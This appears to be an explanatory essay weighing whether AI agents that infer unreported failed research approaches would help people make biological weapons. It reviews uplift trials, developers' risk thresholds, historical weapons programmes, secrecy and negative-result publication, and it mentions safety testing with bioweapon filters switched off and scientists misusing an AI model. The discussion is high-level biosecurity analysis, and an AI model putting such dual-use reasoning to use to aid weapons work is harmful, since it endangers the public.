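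Even the laboratory may not know why an approach failed. Its notebook can show that the signal never appeared, while the explanation written beside that result is only a guess. If the records and interviews don't establish the cause, the organisers should leave the case out when scoring inferences about causes but keep it when scoring inferences about whether an approach failed.

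## Would inferring failed approaches help someone make a biological weapon?

An agent that could identify unreported failures would save time for a team developing a vaccine, but it might also save time for someone developing a weapon. Helping the weapon developer would be uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a tool gives a person. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measures uplift against what the person could achieve with other public resources, such as search engines, published papers and online forums.

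The argument that inferred failures would provide substantial uplift has four premises:

- Knowing which approaches failed saves a lot of effort.
- The relevant failures leave readable traces in the literature.
- An AI agent can read those traces reliably enough for someone to act on them.
- The choice of approach holds the person back more than skill, materials or organisation do.

Inferring failed approaches would be of much use only to someone who can do the laboratory work, and only if the inferences are better than guesses.

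### The value of knowing what failed

Suppose a research project, harmful or not, has ten possible approaches, each takes two months to try, and only one works. A team that tried them in random order would need 5.5 attempts on average, or 11 months. A correct list of four of the nine failures would reduce this to 3.5 attempts, or seven months.

A list of failed approaches saves a team no work if a working approach is already known, because the team does not need to search for one. It saves less work if some of the failures were technical, because an approach that one laboratory carried out badly may work for another.

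Earlier weapons programmes offer some evidence that a record of past problems is valuable. *Book review*, a blogger's account of a study of such programmes, explains that they tended to fail because they neither kept nor shared what their staff had learned. Teams that couldn't solve old problems again had little chance of solving new ones. But much of the lost knowledge was about how to do the work, and an agent that reads public papers could recover only the part that was reflected in them.

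### Silence in restricted research

This kind of inference works poorly on dangerous research because much of that research goes unpublished whatever the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, and that rules often prohibit testing. A laboratory may also drop a line of work because a funder or government has restricted it.

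In the earlier invented example, no follow-up appeared for 80% of failures and 40% of successes, so a lack of follow-up had a likelihood ratio of 2. If secrecy and restrictions prevented any follow-up for 80% of approaches, whether or not they worked, and the old percentages applied to the rest, no follow-up would appear for 96% of failures and 88% of successes. The ratio would fall to 1.09, and an approach with no follow-up would have a 32% chance of having failed, compared with a base rate of 30%.

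Changed methods and falling citations also become weaker evidence of failure. With fewer papers, an agent has fewer protocols to compare, and citations may fall only because few people have permission to continue the work. The agent can't easily correct for this, since the decision to withhold a result may also be secret.

Secrecy doesn't remove the concern entirely, because some methods from open biology could also be used to cause harm, and failures with those methods leave as many traces as failures in any other open field.

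### Discarding the approach that works

Agents' reliability at this is still unknown. With the invented figures, a team that treated every silent approach as a failure would have a 40% chance of discarding the only one of its ten approaches that works. With the restrictions described above, the chance would be 88%. If the team did discard that approach, none of the others would work, and it might give up on a project that could have succeeded.

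A team that can run many trials doesn't have to discard the silent approaches, because it can try them last. In the open field, this would reduce the average number of attempts from 5.5 to 3.7, even though the inferences are often wrong. Weak guidance can therefore be useful, so a high error rate doesn't make the ability harmless.

In the restricted field, the same strategy would only reduce the average to 5.1 attempts. It also depends on the team being able to withstand repeated failures. Each attempt takes time, money and materials, and may attract attention, so the argument applies mainly to groups that already have considerable resources.

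### What held past programmes back

Research on past weapons programmes suggests that choosing an approach was not the main obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined several programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that gathering information and expertise did not guarantee success. Success also depended on a programme's organisation, management and social environment. The same factors constrained smaller efforts by South Africa and by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group.

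Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, develops the argument. Scholars in ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3* agreed that its empirical work was outstanding, and singled out the interviews with people who had worked on the Russian and American programmes. The evidence is good, but it comes from a few programmes, all older than today's AI, and historians can study only the programmes that became known.

Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, made a related criticism of the people who assess such threats. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she used historical cases to show how social factors had shaped American assessments. According to Patel's write-up of one of her talks, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that the work requires. Judging the danger of an AI agent by how many papers it can read would be a similar mistake. But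 Vogel's argument is about how analysts reach their conclusions, and it doesn't establish how much tacit knowledge a weapon needs.

Tacit knowledge includes knowing what has already failed, so an agent that inferred failures correctly would supply some of it. But the agent would not make a group well managed or get its members to share what they learned from their mistakes.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

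*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and co-authors, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, objects that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual describes takes years. It argues that the simplest kinds of misuse would need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard.

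This weakens the case that skill is the main barrier, but it doesn't show that choosing the right approach is. If simple misuse needs only well-documented skills, the person has little reason to search through untried approaches, so a list of failures would be of little use. The list would be more useful to a team attempting something new, but that team would also need the kind of judgment that Jia and colleagues agree is slow to acquire.

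AI may supply some of the missing skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and give advice through video and audio while a person works. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates this practical help from help with written plans, and notes that few public studies have tried to measure the practical kind in a working laboratory.

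### What uplift trials have measured

Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Early trials found little difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews an OpenAI study of 100 people and an exercise by the research organisation RAND, neither of which found a statistically significant effect.

Several later trials found large effects on written or computer-based work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran, and lists no such trial by six other developers as of July 2025. A forum post, *How to solve AI biosecurity*, gives that trial's overall result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on computer-based problems (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026), while Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put novices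 in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page, gives the result of another Anthropic trial, from 2026.

| Trial | Design | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan | Performance was 2.53 times as high with AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks | Accuracy was 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
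| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks | 5.2% completed the main tasks with AI and 6.6% without |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Participants wrote a laboratory protocol | An average of 4.3 critical failures with AI and 11.6 without |

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The AI models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

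The laboratory trial is the best evidence on practical skill, but only nine people completed its main tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62), which is compatible with no benefit or a substantial one. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

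A later analysis suggests that poor choices of materials partly explain the disappointing result. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a co-author reread the notebooks and AI conversations from one of the tasks. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials for it, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

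This is some evidence that choice matters as well as skill. The 41% may overestimate what the others would have achieved with better choices, because people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. The choices were also unlike inferring a hidden failure, because the participants had been given the information needed to work out the right answer. The AI models often got it wrong, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

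None of these trials tested whether AI can infer unreported failures. A trial that did would have to give two groups the same papers, give only one group the AI's inferences, and compare which approaches the groups chose.

### Developers' assessments

Developers also publish judgements of how much their models could help. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some of its upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk level, mainly because they might help people with little scientific training.

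*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was more reassuring, judging that a model called Beam adds no material biological weapons capability beyond that of models anyone can already download. This comparison is useful for deciding whether releasing Beam made things worse, but it doesn't show that the downloadable models are harmless. As those models improve, a new model can be more capable than its predecessors and still add little.

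Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to produce known weapons, and the company treats its recent models as having crossed it. The higher one concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines it as the ability to replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is the main barrier to such work. Treating knowledge as the main barrier favours the case for uplift more than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history does, because in that history expertise was not enough without good organisation.

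Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold, citing its weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only experts would catch. This doesn't rule out that the model could help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had changed the wording of the threshold from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, which is harder to meet. In June, Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

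Two remarks in these assessments concern a similar ability. Experts who tested Mythos Preview found that it was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. Some of Anthropic's scientists found that Mythos 5.1 "helped sort good options from bad", but their plans were still only marginally feasible. Neither remark shows how well a model would infer failures from the literature, because a model can reject a bad plan using general scientific knowledge without noticing that anyone has tried it.

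### Novices and trained teams

A shorter list of options helps people more if they can carry out the options that remain. In the open-field example, someone choosing at random would pick the right approach first 10% of the time, and someone who put the silent approaches last would do so about 27% of the time. Suppose a novice can complete the right approach once in 20 tries, and a trained team can complete it 60% of the time. Putting the silent approaches last would raise the novice's chance of success on the first attempt from 0.5% to 1.4%, and the team's from 6% to 16%. Both chances rise by the same factor, but the team gains ten percentage points and the novice less than one.

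A trained team would also be better at using the inferences. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An expert might recognise that a laboratory had abandoned an approach for lack of money, where a novice would accept the agent's claim that the approach had failed.

Very experienced teams may gain less because they already know many of the failures. Chan and colleagues expect state programmes to see a smaller relative gain than other groups for this reason, although even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a programme has specialists and advanced equipment. They expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, and to remain limited by their practical skills. A competent team working outside its own specialty may therefore gain the most from inferred failures.

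Reports of actual misuse also suggest that the users involved are trained. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the biological cases involved scientists, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. The scientists' research could have supported weapons development, but that doesn't show that they intended to make a weapon. Five detected cases also can't show how often novices try, since novices may ask less specific questions or be harder to tell apart from curious students.

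### Testing with harmless stand-ins

Nobody should test this ability by asking an agent to find failed approaches in dangerous research, because a successful test would produce the list that people are worried about. Developers already use harmless tasks to test other abilities. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with AI specialists and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease.

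The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can provide much of the specialist knowledge that planning requires. But the exercise had only five teams, and nobody tested the plans.

Later exercises were less impressive on feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of its next model, in which no plan from a biological stand-in exercise had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature, but it sometimes cited work that was only superficially relevant and misjudged which technical details mattered. Those weaknesses would also hinder an agent trying to explain why a line of research had stopped.

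The test proposed earlier, using notebooks from research on flies, yeast and garden plants, would be a suitable substitute for testing whether an agent can infer failures in a restricted field. A poor result would be fairly reassuring, since an agent that can't find failures in open research is unlikely to find them where much less is public. A good result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have succeeded by relying on the fact that most working approaches in those fields get a follow-up, and it would lose that advantage in a restricted field.

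The organisers could reduce this problem by deleting most of the papers at random and running the agent again. This would simulate papers being kept secret for reasons unrelated to their results, though real restrictions are unlikely to be random.

Even a test that more closely resembles dangerous work may not predict performance in that work. Anthropic plans to stop reporting one of its automated biological tests because it doubts the scores show whether the answers would work in practice. The automatic grading can pass answers that wouldn't work and reject some that might.

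### Publishing negative results

Many scientists want laboratories to publish their failures. If they did, readers wouldn't have to infer failures from missing reports, and the published reports might also explain why the experiments failed. A published failure would be more useful than an agent's guess to someone with harmful aims, so negative results can be hazardous information.

In most of biology, the risk of helping someone make a weapon is a poor reason to withhold failed results. The unreported animals in Utrecht, the faulty antibodies and the wrong claims about fly immunity all wasted other scientists' effort, and publishing those failures would hardly help someone make a weapon. Any case for withholding applies only to the few results from work that a reviewer would have considered too dangerous to publish in detail if it had succeeded. Among these, a sound null result is more sensitive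 than a technical failure because it gives a better reason to abandon the idea.

Withholding results also creates safety risks. A laboratory that doesn't know a hazardous experiment has failed may repeat it, with the same risk of an accident. People developing vaccines and treatments may also need to know what didn't work. And each withheld result leaves a gap in the literature that wasn't caused by failure, which makes the literature less reliable for honest readers as well as malicious ones.

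One compromise would be to publish most negative results openly and let only approved researchers see the rest. Anthropic similarly restricts access to some of Mythos 5.1's biological capabilities. It would be difficult to decide which results to restrict. A filter as broad as the one that blocked most of Claude Opus 5.5's tasks in *Science Prediction Universe* would still hide many negative results from most researchers.

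Approval would also have to depend on more than qualifications. All five biological cases that Anthropic disrupted involved scientists, and Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass checks designed to keep other people out. Reviewers would need to ask what a researcher plans to do with the withheld results, and why the published ones aren't enough.
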